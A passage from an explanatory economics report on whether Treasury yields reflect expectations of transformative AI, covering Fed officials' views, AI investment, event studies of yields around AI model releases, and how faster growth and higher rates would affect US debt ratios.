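Brooks called the week a natural experiment, but an election and a strong jobs report also affected yields that week. News about data centre permits also matters mainly for investment in the next few years. If borrowing to build data centres had raised expected rates until about 2030, a setback would lower two-year and ten-year yields and leave the rate for 2036 to 2046 unchanged, which is what happened. The episode is better evidence against the idea that investors had priced in a lasting rise in growth, because bad news for AI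 might then have lowered the distant rate too. The following week, the thirty-year yield rose by 0.22 percentage points, its largest weekly rise since April 2025, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). The government also reported that week that inflation had accelerated.

The October episode is also hard to interpret, because investors who become worried about risky company debt often move their money into Treasuries for safety, which lowers yields whatever they think about growth. The two scares had different results, so they don't show what caused this year's rise. Researchers have to compare many events, such as the releases of new AI models, to separate the effect of AI news from everything else.

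### Warsh and his colleagues

Warsh, the Fed chair, expects AI to cut costs and inflation, allowing lower interest rates. In a newspaper column in November 2025, shortly before he was chosen for the job, he predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force" (Levin 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*).

At a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, Warsh said AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. But he spent more time than before on the risks, including job losses and a fall in share prices if the returns on AI investment disappoint. He did not mention inflation, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026), although many of his colleagues blame the data centre boom for raising it.

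Their reply has two parts, the first of which concerns the present. Data centres use huge numbers of computer chips and a lot of electricity and copper, which has made them more expensive for everyone else. Prices of personal computers and related equipment rose by 9.7% in a year, and smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, has said that AI's effect on prices is clear but its effect on productivity is still uncertain.

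The other part concerns the long run. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, argued, much as Barr had in February, that permanently faster productivity growth could raise companies' demand for funds. Interest rates could then rise even if inflation fell.

Warsh and Jefferson could both be right, because Warsh is talking mainly about nominal rates and Jefferson about the neutral real rate. A common rule of thumb sets the Fed's rate at the neutral real rate, plus inflation, plus half the amount by which inflation exceeds 2%. With a neutral rate of 1.5% and inflation of 3%, the rule gives 5%. If AI lowers inflation to 2%, the Fed can cut its rate to 3.5%. If AI also raises the neutral rate to 2.5%, the rule gives 4.5%. The Fed's rate is then lower than the original 5%, but the real rate has risen from 2% to 2.5%.

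Evidence about transformative AI has to come from the real rate, and standard theory supports Jefferson's view of it. If growth stays far above its long-run average, as Warsh thinks it might, trying to hold real rates below the neutral rate would bring inflation back. The Fed has so far raised its rate under Warsh.

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, shares some of Warsh's optimism. She said in June that AI had probably already kept inflation and interest rates lower than they would have been without it, partly because the US government's heavy borrowing would otherwise be a more pressing problem (The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026)). She did not estimate by how much. If she is right, AI could be lowering yields, contrary to the 2023 argument that it should raise them.

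### Whether traders would correct a mistake

The third premise is that the market uses information well. Economists defend it by arguing that if long bonds were clearly overpriced, competing traders would sell them until they no longer were. Someone who believes explosive growth is likely can try to profit this way, but the trade is less attractive than it looks.

The trader borrows the thirty-year bond from the example above, sells it for $407, and hopes to buy it back for less. If the trader thinks explosive growth has a 50% chance and everyone else comes to agree, the price falls to $206 and the trader makes $201. But if yields fall by one point first, perhaps because of a recession, the bond's price rises to $549. The trader has then lost $142 and must put up more collateral or close the position. Waiting also costs about 1.4% a year, because the trader has to pay the lender what the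 bond would have earned, about 5.3% a year at present, and earns something near the Fed's rate of 3.75% to 4% on the proceeds.

A trader who thinks the market is overlooking a 10% chance can gain at most 10%, which seven years of these costs would use up. The thirty-year yield moved by 0.22 points in one week of November, enough to change this bond's price by more than 6%. In a market that moves this much, a mispricing of 0.35 points could last for years, and nobody could easily prove it was there. If the market is ignoring a 50% chance, though, the gain would be almost half the bond's price. That would be worth some risk, so it's harder to believe that every large investor would pass it up.

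The people most confident about AI also have better investments available than bets against bonds. They can buy shares in chipmakers or start companies, and if they are right, a successful AI company could multiply their money many times over, whereas selling a bond short can never earn more than the price of the bond. Halperin observed that people in San Francisco have put tens of billions of dollars and their own careers behind their beliefs. That money has mostly gone into AI companies rather than bets against Treasuries, so bond yields may reflect little of their opinion.

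Traders who followed the 2023 advice have done well so far. An inflation-linked bond with a single payment in thirty years would have cost $619 per $1,000 at the end of 2022, when the yield was 1.6%. With 26 years left and a yield of 3.1%, it costs about $447, which is 28% less. This shows how quickly a yield that supposedly contains a thirty-year forecast can change. It does not show that the market had overlooked AI, since a seller would have made the same profit if inflation and the Fed caused the whole rise in the yield.

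Halperin also cited an episode from February 2026 as evidence that investors look far ahead. An essay by the firm Citrini, written as if from June 2028, described AI replacing office workers and consumer spending collapsing. It was widely read, and share prices fell soon afterwards. If the essay caused the fall, investors do care about what AI may do to the economy years from now. But the essay contained no new facts, so it should not have moved prices much if investors had already thought the matter through.

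### What AI investment implies

Company spending is also evidence of what people with money at stake believe about AI, and Wachter and Wachter used it to estimate how much growth the companies must expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, or about 14% of all private fixed investment in the United States, and the estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion.

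If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, investment of $155 billion a year would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. The firms are due to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, which is enough to replace what wears out and raise the stock to about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times its old size. A profit-maximising firm expands its capital in proportion to its productivity. So if the firms have judged their investment correctly, AI must be making them about 2.7 times as productive.

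That sector was only about 3% of the economy, but the gain is large enough to add about 5% to GDP by 2030 on its own. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years before 2030.

| Scenario | Probability | Further jumps | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% | none | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 50% | one | 20% | 19% |
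| Singularity | 25% | two | 58% | 39% |

The firms' share prices imply that the chance of a jump after 2030 is about 4% a year. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year.

When AI makes up nearly the whole economy in this model, the safe interest rate rises by only half a point, from 3.63% to 4.16%, while the extra return on shares rises by about three points. The yearly 4% chance of a jump raises expected consumption growth by about 3.7 points, and if that growth were certain, the Ramsey rule with σ at 1 would raise the safe rate by the same amount. Bonds are worth most to investors in the 24 years out of 25 when there is no jump and growth is ordinary, so the rare booms have little effect on bond prices.

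The result depends on how risk-averse investors are. Wachter and Wachter use a risk aversion of 3. With a value of 1, the safe rate rises by almost two percentage points, and with a value of 6 it rises by less than a tenth of a point.

These results remove much of the apparent conflict between technology firms' spending on AI and today's bond yields. Executives can reasonably spend a trillion dollars a year on AI, and investors can expect very fast average growth, while real yields stay near 3%. Today's yields would be hard to explain only if investors were nearly certain that 30% growth was coming soon.

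The estimate assumes that the firms are investing sensibly, as Jessica Wachter agreed on the June call. The firms may be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. They may also be in a race in which each builds as though it will win most of the market, although not all of them can. For single firms, the required gain from AI is 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle, which is spending the most relative to its size.

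Even if firms turn out to be wrong about AI, their optimism can raise the real interest rate while the investment boom lasts, as in Caballero's model. Part of today's 2.91% could therefore come from mistaken hopes for AI.

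## How bond yields have moved around AI model releases

If expectations about AI affect bond yields, yields should move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the release of new AI models. Under the standard theory, yields should rise when a new model makes rapid growth or extinction look closer.

### How an event study works

An event study compares prices shortly before and shortly after news. Suppose the ten-year yield is 4.30% three weeks before a model's release and 4.20% three weeks after. The release might have caused the fall, but so might an inflation report or a speech by the Fed chair during those six weeks. Averaging over many releases helps, because unrelated news should push yields up about as often as down. If other news typically moves the yield by 30 basis points over six weeks, the average over 30 separate releases would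 typically be off by about 5.5 basis points. An average fall of 10 basis points would then start to look like more than chance.

The method works only if the timing of releases is unrelated to other news that moves bond yields. That is plausible if labs release models when the engineering is finished, whatever the markets are doing.

The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates, from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. Andrews and Farboodi included the major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four companies appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers. Six dates are in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

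The study measured yields from 15 trading days (three weeks) before each release to 15 trading days after it, then repeated this with 30 days on either side. The window needs to start before the release because some outsiders see a model early. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Investors can also take time to understand what a model can do, so the window needs to continue well after the release. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares plunged on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model.

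There are so many releases that their windows overlap. For example, 13 November 2025 was one trading day after GPT-5.1, two before Grok 4.1 and three before Gemini 3 Pro. For their main results, Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated the typical path of yields around a release, assuming that yields follow the same path around every release and that the effects of neighbouring releases add up. The change in yields on 13 November is then the sum of the three releases' effects, plus noise.

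In simple averages across AI model releases, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. TIPS yields fell too, so the fall did not just reflect a change in expected inflation. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a bond with a single payment in thirty years by about 3%.

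### Whether the fall could be chance

A p-value is the probability of a movement at least this large if releases had no effect on yields. Economists usually want it below 0.05 and treat anything between 0.05 and 0.10 as weak evidence. Andrews and Farboodi calculated the p-value several ways because each method relies on a different assumption.

The permutation test compares the path of yields around the real release dates with the paths around 5,000 sets of fake dates, drawn at random with the same number in each year as the real ones. If releases do not affect yields, the real path should look like one of the fake-date paths. The test assumes that a lab could have released its model on any trading day of the year, so it can go wrong if one lab's release prompts a rival to release sooner.

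The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including their clustering, and shifts the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. A genuine link between releases and yields should disappear when the two no longer line up. The test allows any pattern in the release dates but assumes that daily changes in yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

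They also had to correct for testing twelve maturities, seven of Treasuries and five of TIPS, because testing more maturities makes a striking result by chance more likely. To get the corrected p-value, they compared the largest movement among the twelve with the largest movement in the fake data.

The fall in yields over the 15-day window is significant at the 5% level under the permutation test (corrected p = 0.039) and at the 10% level under the time-shift test (corrected p = 0.080). The fall over the 30-day window is not significant at the 10% level under either test (corrected p = 0.132 and 0.150, respectively), and that estimate is noisier because the longer window includes more unrelated news. Correcting for the use of two windows doubles the smaller p-value in each test, to 0.078 and 0.16, so the evidence from all 30 releases together is suggestive at best.

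### Releases that brought forecasts forward

A new model can beat expectations or disappoint, and an average over all releases mixes the two. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. On one of its questions, over 1,900 participants have forecast when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test (holding a conversation that a sceptical judge cannot tell from a human's), have general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge tests.

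A release counted as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast date moved earlier in the 15 trading days either side of it. By this measure, 17 releases were good news and 13 were bad news. Yields fell clearly only around the good-news releases. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and no different from chance.

| Test | Releases | Corrected p-value, 15-day window | Corrected p-value, 30-day window |
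|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | All | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Time shift | All | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Permutation | Good news | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Time shift | Good news | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Permutation | Bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Time shift | Bad news | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank correlation | All | 0.003 | 0.441 |

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, especially when the groups are this small. The rank correlation test compares them directly. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the forecast date moved and again by how far yields moved, then checked whether the two rankings agreed. For ten-year TIPS over the 15-day window, the correlation is 0.61, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Shuffling one ranking at random 5,000 times rarely produced agreement as close, and the corrected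 p-value of 0.003 is the lowest in the paper. Over the 30-day window, the correlation is only 0.22 and is no longer statistically significant.

Yields did not rise around the 13 bad-news releases, although bad news should raise yields if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level machine intelligence will arrive before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. This support is thin, because the probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, and almost all of the difference comes from the earliest releases.

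### Checks for coincidence

With so few releases, one or two coincidences could produce the pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude 1 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and bank failures send investors to Treasuries, which lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the estimates leaving out each release in turn, then each possible pair and group of three. Yields still fell around the good-news releases, although leaving out some pairs or groups of three made the fall statistically insignificant.

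Labs might also tend to release models at times when yields fall for other reasons. To check this, the two economists drew their fake dates from one type of event at a time: Fed meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports, jobs reports, retail sales reports or Treasury auctions. At long maturities, the fall around good-news releases remained unusual compared with each set of dates. It also remained significant after they controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news.

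They then split the sample into three periods, one ending in December 2023, one covering 2024 and one covering 2025. Yields fell around good-news releases in all three periods, but around bad-news releases they fell in some and rose in others.

The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the labs, moved around releases much as they did at other times. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* reports that Andrews and Farboodi had noticed modest rises in the S&P 500 in their earlier sample. The lack of unusual movement does not contradict the bond results, since faster growth can raise or lower share prices. Nvidia's shares are also so volatile that only a large move around a release would stand out. Yields on highly rated company bonds, by contrast, fell around good-news releases much as Treasury yields did.

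### What the fall would mean in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the Ramsey rule to work out how far investors' beliefs must have changed, based on the TIPS rates that investors can lock in today for loans starting in ten years. In this model, lower expected growth reduces all of these rates by the same amount, as does a lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that savings no longer matter. Greater uncertainty about growth reduces the most distant rates most, because its effects compound. The rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon, 0.098 percentage points per release, so uncertainty seems to explain very little of the decline.

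If the whole fall in yields came from lower expected growth, each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points. This assumes a σ of 0.5, at which a one-point change in growth moves the interest rate by two points. If the fall came instead from a lower chance of an extreme outcome, each release lowered the annual chance by about 0.098 percentage points.

Over 30 releases, these effects add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected yearly consumption growth or a fall of 2.93 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both totals are hard to believe. Investors who expected consumption to grow by 2% a year in late 2022 would have expected only about 0.5% three years later. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.93 points, it must have started at least that high, which means a chance of about 59% within thirty years. It would also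 have added almost three points to real yields, yet the thirty-year real yield at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%, so without this risk the yield would have been about −1.3%.

Andrews and Farboodi do not take the figures literally either, noting that the model assumes people can insure against every risk. The model also treats AI's effect on growth as unrelated to the chance of an extreme outcome, although more capable AI would presumably affect both.

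A lower risk of extinction should raise the prices of Treasury and TIPS bonds of the same maturity by the same percentage. If the chance of avoiding extinction over the next twenty years rises from 90% to 92%, for example, bonds of either type that pay out in twenty years should rise in price by about 2.2%. Around the releases, however, Treasuries rose relative to TIPS, though the evidence is only marginally significant and comes from maturities of nine years or more. A lower risk of extinction therefore cannot explain the whole fall in Treasury yields. Investors may also have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

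In several other theories, good news about AI can lower yields without lowering expected growth. The effect could come from the households that lose out in Maresca's model, the wealthy savers in Caballero's or the people insuring themselves against a singularity in Chen's. It could also come from a belief that AI makes government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default barely moved. Companies may also delay investments they cannot undo if they expect better technology soon, which reduces borrowing and lowers interest rates today (Chetty 2007). This might describe the customers of the companies building data centres, but not those companies themselves.

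### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), examined 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, with DeepSeek as a fifth lab. It estimated that yields fell 0.21 points per release, about twice the later figure, and concluded that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effects on growth. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought growth expectations might rise and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". Farboodi suggested that investors might fear job losses and greater inequality, but said there was no specific evidence for this.

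In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi used the median change instead of the average and found an effect of similar size, but the evidence was weaker. Over the 15-day window, the p-value was 0.038 for thirty-year Treasuries and 0.150 for ten-year ones. By July 2026, they no longer said which way growth expectations had moved. They now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and that what the fall in yields implies about growth depends on the economic model.

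Both 2025 versions also report that yields moved about as far around releases as at other times, but more often downwards. This surprised the two economists, who had expected unusually large movements in either direction. The two findings are compatible, because a steady fall of 10 basis points would hardly show up among ordinary movements of 30. The case for a link between AI and yields therefore depends entirely on the direction of the movements.

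The revisions also show how many choices the researchers had to make. In 2025, they dated Google's Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024, but in 2026 they dated it to 30 January 2025. They also moved xAI's Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024. In September 2025, they reported that forecasts of "weakly general" AI moved earlier around releases, while forecasts for the more demanding question showed no clear change. The 2026 version uses that question to sort the releases. The p-values do not correct for choices like these. Yields fell in every version, which is some reassurance, though the versions share many of the same releases.

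### Open-weight models

Some companies publish the weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download, modify and run the models. Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's samples are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Björkegren repeated the study with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between November 2022 and August 2025, including those of Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The table gives the change in yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it.

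| Bond | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| Thirty-year Treasury | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |
| Ten-year TIPS | −12.4 | +6.5 | 18.9 |
| Thirty-year TIPS | −9.6 | +6.8 | 16.4 |

The falls in yields around closed-model releases are statistically significant. The rises around open-weight releases are only marginally significant for Treasuries and insignificant for TIPS, but the difference between the two kinds of release is significant for all four bonds. TIPS yields moved less than Treasury yields because expected inflation also rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones.

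By Björkegren's calculation, the 2025 estimates imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. When he pools all 47 models, the effect is close to zero. This makes the implausible total much easier to explain. If open-weight models raised yields by nearly as much as closed models lowered them, investors' beliefs about growth and extinction may have hardly changed on balance.

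Neither capability nor Chinese origin explains the pattern, although open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones and Chinese labs are more likely to publish their weights. Björkegren found no consistent difference by a model's Arena score or its distance from the best model at the time, and no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open-weight models.

He also found no clear difference between releases that brought forward the forecast date for general AI and releases that pushed it back, which casts some doubt on Andrews and Farboodi's split. His sample mixes open and closed models, though, and opposite reactions to the two could hide a difference. Among closed models alone, yields fell further when the forecast date moved forward, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, bringing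 it to 44 dates, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

Open-weight and closed models use much the same technology, so the pace of AI progress alone cannot explain why yields move in opposite directions after the two kinds of release. Beliefs about who will gain from AI might explain it. Closed models could mainly enrich a few companies, while open-weight models let many firms use AI cheaply. If bond buyers expect to share in the growth only from open-weight models, yields should fall when closed models improve and rise when open-weight ones do. Björkegren suggests another explanation, that open-weight models lead more firms to borrow to invest in AI. He has no direct evidence for either explanation, and the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news.

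### How much 30 releases can show

The overlap between windows is a serious statistical weakness. There were about 800 trading days between November 2022 and December 2025, and 30 windows of 61 days add up to 1,830, so the average day falls in more than two windows. Few days are left for comparison, especially in 2025. If the 30 releases provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the typical error in the earlier example rises from 5.5 basis points to 9.5, nearly as large as the fall itself. The fake dates in the permutation test overlap too, so its p-values already allow for much of this problem.

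A fall in yields is also weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI. Investors who expected AI only to lower inflation, allowing the Fed to cut interest rates, would also buy bonds after an impressive release. Around the good-news releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities, which fits that modest expectation better than a change in beliefs about the 2040s. But rates for loans starting in ten years also fell, which a few years of easier monetary policy would not explain.

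The results weaken the argument from low yields, which assumes that good news about AI raises yields. If yields really do fall around model releases, investors could be expecting a great deal from AI while yields stay low. The sample ends just before yields rose in 2026. Models released since then would provide a fairer test because they did not influence the choice of method.

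## How the debt ratio responds when growth and interest rates rise together

Whatever has pushed yields up this year, the government has to pay them on everything it borrows. Whether its debt then becomes harder to carry depends on how fast the economy grows at the same time. Economists work this out with a formula:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − primary balance

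Here r is the average interest rate on the whole debt and g is the growth rate of GDP, both nominal. The primary balance is a share of next year's GDP and is negative when the government runs a primary deficit.

The average interest rate on federal debt differs from today's bond yield because it covers bonds the Treasury sold in many years. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, divide a year's net interest by the debt at the end of the previous year plus half of the year's primary deficit, since the government borrows that amount gradually over the year. On CBO's figures for 2026, this is $1,039 billion divided by $30,579 billion, or 3.4%. The ten-year yield is about 5%, so the average will climb as older debt matures.

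### The US starting point

Growth has usually been higher than the interest rate in the United States. CBPP's *Difference Between Economic Growth Rates and Treasury Interest Rates* finds that it was higher on average over 223 years of data starting in 1792. Over the past 15 years, real growth averaged 2.2% and the real interest rate on federal debt averaged 0.9%, according to *CBO Projects Possible Debt Spiral, as R Exceeds G* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

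In CBO's February 2026 baseline, this advantage disappears in fiscal year 2031, when the average interest rate on federal debt overtakes economic growth, with both at about 3.8%. Ma (2026), in *A U.S. 'debt spiral' could start soon*, reports that CBO expects the interest rate to reach 3.9% in the last years before 2036. By 2056 it is projected to be 4.2%, against growth of 3.5%. Net interest rises from $1.0 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2036, or 4.6% of GDP, and the debt ratio reaches 120%.

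The crossing date is imprecise. Because r and g are so close, a small revision to either one can move it by many years. A year earlier, CBO's projections had put it in 2046, as Auerbach and Gale point out. The crossing itself also has little immediate effect on debt. If the debt ratio is 110% and r is a tenth of a point above g, the gap adds about 0.1 points to the ratio that year, while a primary deficit of 2% of GDP adds two points. Auerbach and Gale also calculated that if the average interest rate stayed at its 2027 level until 2056, the debt ratio would still rise to 152%, compared with 175% in the baseline. Rising interest rates therefore explain about a third of the projected increase.

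Once r is above g, however, the debt ratio stops rising only if the government runs a primary surplus. CRFB puts the surplus needed in 2056 at 0.7% of GDP, the difference between r and g. The required surplus is that difference multiplied by the debt ratio, so 0.7% is correct if the ratio is 100%, but if it is 175%, the surplus needed is about 1.2% of GDP.

CBO expected the ten-year yield to average 4.1% this year and 4.4% from 2031, according to the Peterson Foundation, which also campaigns on the federal debt. Yields have risen since February, and by 8 October the ten-year yield was more than a percentage point above CBO's projections, according to CRFB's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). CBO estimates released that day imply a debt ratio of 124% in 2036 if rates average half a point above the baseline, and 133% if they average one and a half points above it. With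 rates one point higher, the ratio would be close to 128% and the yearly interest bill $2.7 trillion, according to CRFB's *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt* (2026). Over thirty years, the same extra point would bring the ratio to 222%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *CBO Tests a One-Point Interest-Rate Increase* (2026). None of these estimates includes extra growth.

### One extra point of growth

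Suppose a government has a debt ratio of 100%, a primary deficit of 2.5% of GDP, an average interest rate of 3.5% and growth of 4%, which is close to the US position. Next year's ratio is 100 × 1.035 / 1.04 + 2.5, or 102.0%. If growth is 5% and the interest rate stays the same, the ratio is 101.1%. If the interest rate also rises by a point, to 4.5%, the ratio is again 102.0%.

These differences add up over a decade:

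| Change from r = 3.5% and g = 4% | Debt ratio after ten years |
|---|---|
| No change | 120% |
| g one point higher | 110% |
| g one point higher, r half a point higher | 115% |
| g and r both one point higher | 120% |
| r one point higher now, g one point higher after five years | 125% |
| g one point higher now, r one point higher after five years | 115% |

The third row is close to the pattern in past data, where real rates rose by about half a point for each extra point of growth that forecasters expected. The fifth row may be closer to the present, because borrowing for data centres has come before any extra output.

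The debt ratio can still rise when growth exceeds the interest rate if the primary deficit is large enough. At 4% growth and a 3.5% interest rate, a permanent primary deficit of 2.5% of GDP would push the ratio up until it reached 520%. At 5% growth and the same interest rate, the ratio would settle at 175%. If the growth and interest rates were equal, the ratio would rise by 2.5 points a year indefinitely.

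When r rises as much as g, extra growth can lower the debt ratio in only two ways. It can improve the primary balance, if tax receipts grow faster than spending, or it can shrink, relative to GDP, the old debt that the government has not yet refinanced. Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, doubts that the budget effect would be enough by itself: "Stronger growth will help, but it's not enough" (quoted in Pringle 2026, *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion*).

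### Expected growth and surprise growth

The Treasury fixes the interest on most of its bonds when it sells them. If buyers expect fast growth, and growth raises rates in the standard way, they demand a higher yield from the start. The government then gains on those bonds only if growth is faster than buyers expected, because it keeps paying the old rate while GDP and tax receipts rise.

How long the gain lasts depends on how soon the debt matures. GAO's *Federal Debt Management* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives the maturities of US debt in September 2025:

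| Time until the debt matures | Share of debt |
|---|---|
| One year or less | 33% |
| One to five years | 35% |
| Five to ten years | 14% |
| Ten to twenty years | 9% |
| More than twenty years | 9% |

About two thirds of the debt will mature within five years, and the Treasury will have to refinance it at whatever yields investors then demand. In fiscal year 2025, it refinanced $9.1 trillion and borrowed another $1.9 trillion.

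Suppose growth unexpectedly rises from 4% to 5% and stays there, and yields on new debt also rise by one point. With these maturities, the debt ratio in the example reaches about 117% after ten years instead of 120%, because the old debt still pays the lower rates. CBO's sensitivity estimates, which Auerbach and Gale quote, show a similar effect for inflation. If interest rates alone are 0.1 percentage points higher than expected for ten years, the 2035 debt ratio is 0.8 points higher. If inflation is also 0.1 points higher, the ratio is 0.5 points lower than in the baseline, because GDP grows faster than the interest bill.

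Early warning makes the gain smaller. If everyone learned today that growth would jump in ten years, only 18% of the existing debt would still be outstanding by then. Investors would also demand higher yields on long bonds right away. In the earlier example, in which growth jumps from 2% to 30% after ten years, the thirty-year real yield rises to 22% at once. A government that kept selling thirty-year bonds would pay that rate for a decade while its economy grew by 2% a year. It could avoid most of this by borrowing for less than ten years at a time, but it would then have to refinance everything at 31% once the boom began.

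### An explosive surprise

Suppose growth unexpectedly jumps overnight to 30% a year, and the yield on all new borrowing goes to 31%, the Ramsey figure for σ = 1. For simplicity, inflation and the primary balance are both zero. The debt ratio starts at 100%, and the old debt pays 3.4% interest. The Treasury refinances each year's maturing debt halfway through the year, on average, and borrows to pay the interest.

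| Years after the jump | Old debt (% of GDP) | Debt at the new rate (% of GDP) | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 52 | 31 | 83% |
| 3 | 23 | 44 | 67% |
| 5 | 9 | 52 | 61% |
| 10 | 1 | 57 | 58% |

The ratio falls by 17 percentage points in the first year, when two thirds of the debt still carries the old rate and GDP is 30% larger. By the fifth year, most of the debt carries a 31% rate, and the ratio has almost stopped falling. It reaches its lowest point after about nine years and then rises slowly, because the interest rate is now one point above the growth rate.

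The boom therefore cuts the debt ratio once, by about 40 points. A continuing primary deficit of 2.5% of GDP would raise the ten-year figure to about 84%, still far below the 120% in the example without a boom. Explosive growth would probably also change taxes and spending a great deal, so the true figure could be well above or below 84%.

### What bondholders would lose

The government gains at its lenders' expense. Suppose a bond pays $5 a year for thirty years and then repays $100. If investors can earn 31% a year elsewhere, they will pay only about $16 for it. Nearly all of that is the value of the coupons, since the final $100 repayment adds about 3 cents.

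| Time to maturity | Price if yields rise from 5% to 6% | Price if yields rise to 10% | Price if yields rise to 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $98 | $91 | $65 |
| 5 years | $96 | $81 | $38 |
| 10 years | $93 | $69 | $22 |
| 30 years | $86 | $53 | $16 |

With US maturities and an average coupon of 3.4%, the whole debt would lose nearly half its value. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Presentation to TBAC* (2026) puts marketable debt at $31.4 trillion in late July, so the loss would be about $15 trillion.

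Anyone who held a bond to maturity would still receive every dollar promised. But after thirty years of 30% growth, GDP would be about 2,600 times larger, so a $100 repayment would be the same share of GDP as 4 cents is today.

Pension funds and life insurers buy many of the longest bonds because they have promised people fixed payments decades ahead. Higher yields also lower the present value of those promises, so these firms could often still pay what they owe in dollars. Their customers would bear the loss, since a fixed pension would buy a shrinking share of the economy's output. Money market funds would lose little because they hold short-term debt. They had $8.3 trillion in February 2026, mostly in funds that hold only government debt and loans backed by it. GAO found that investment funds of all kinds were the largest buyers at Treasury auctions, followed by securities dealers and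 foreign investors.

The Federal Reserve holds about $4.5 trillion of the debt, and part of the government's gain on those bonds is illusory. The Fed passes its profits to the Treasury, and it paid for many of its bonds by creating bank deposits, on which it pays an interest rate that can change overnight. If that rate rose to 31%, the Fed's losses would offset the Treasury's gain on the bonds financed by those deposits. The Treasury's figures imply that these make up about $1.1 trillion of the Fed's holdings. The bonds financed by coins, banknotes and the Treasury's own cash at the Fed are not affected, because none of these pay interest.

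Large losses could also force the government to spend some of its windfall on rescues. In Britain in 2022, investors worried about Prime Minister Liz Truss's tax and spending plans and sold long government bonds. As prices fell, funds that had borrowed against such bonds had to sell more of them, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds briefly to restore order (EconoFact's *Federal Debt and the Risk of a Fiscal Crisis* (2026)). A jump to 31% would be far larger than any rise in that episode. If banks and insurers failed, the government would probably protect their customers.

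### Inflation-linked and short-term debt

TIPS make up 7% of US debt. They protect against inflation but not against faster real growth. If growth and interest rates both rose to 30% a year while prices stayed stable, the principal of TIPS would not change, and a thirty-year TIPS bond with a 3% coupon would fall to about 10 cents on the dollar. The government's windfall would be as large as on an ordinary bond.

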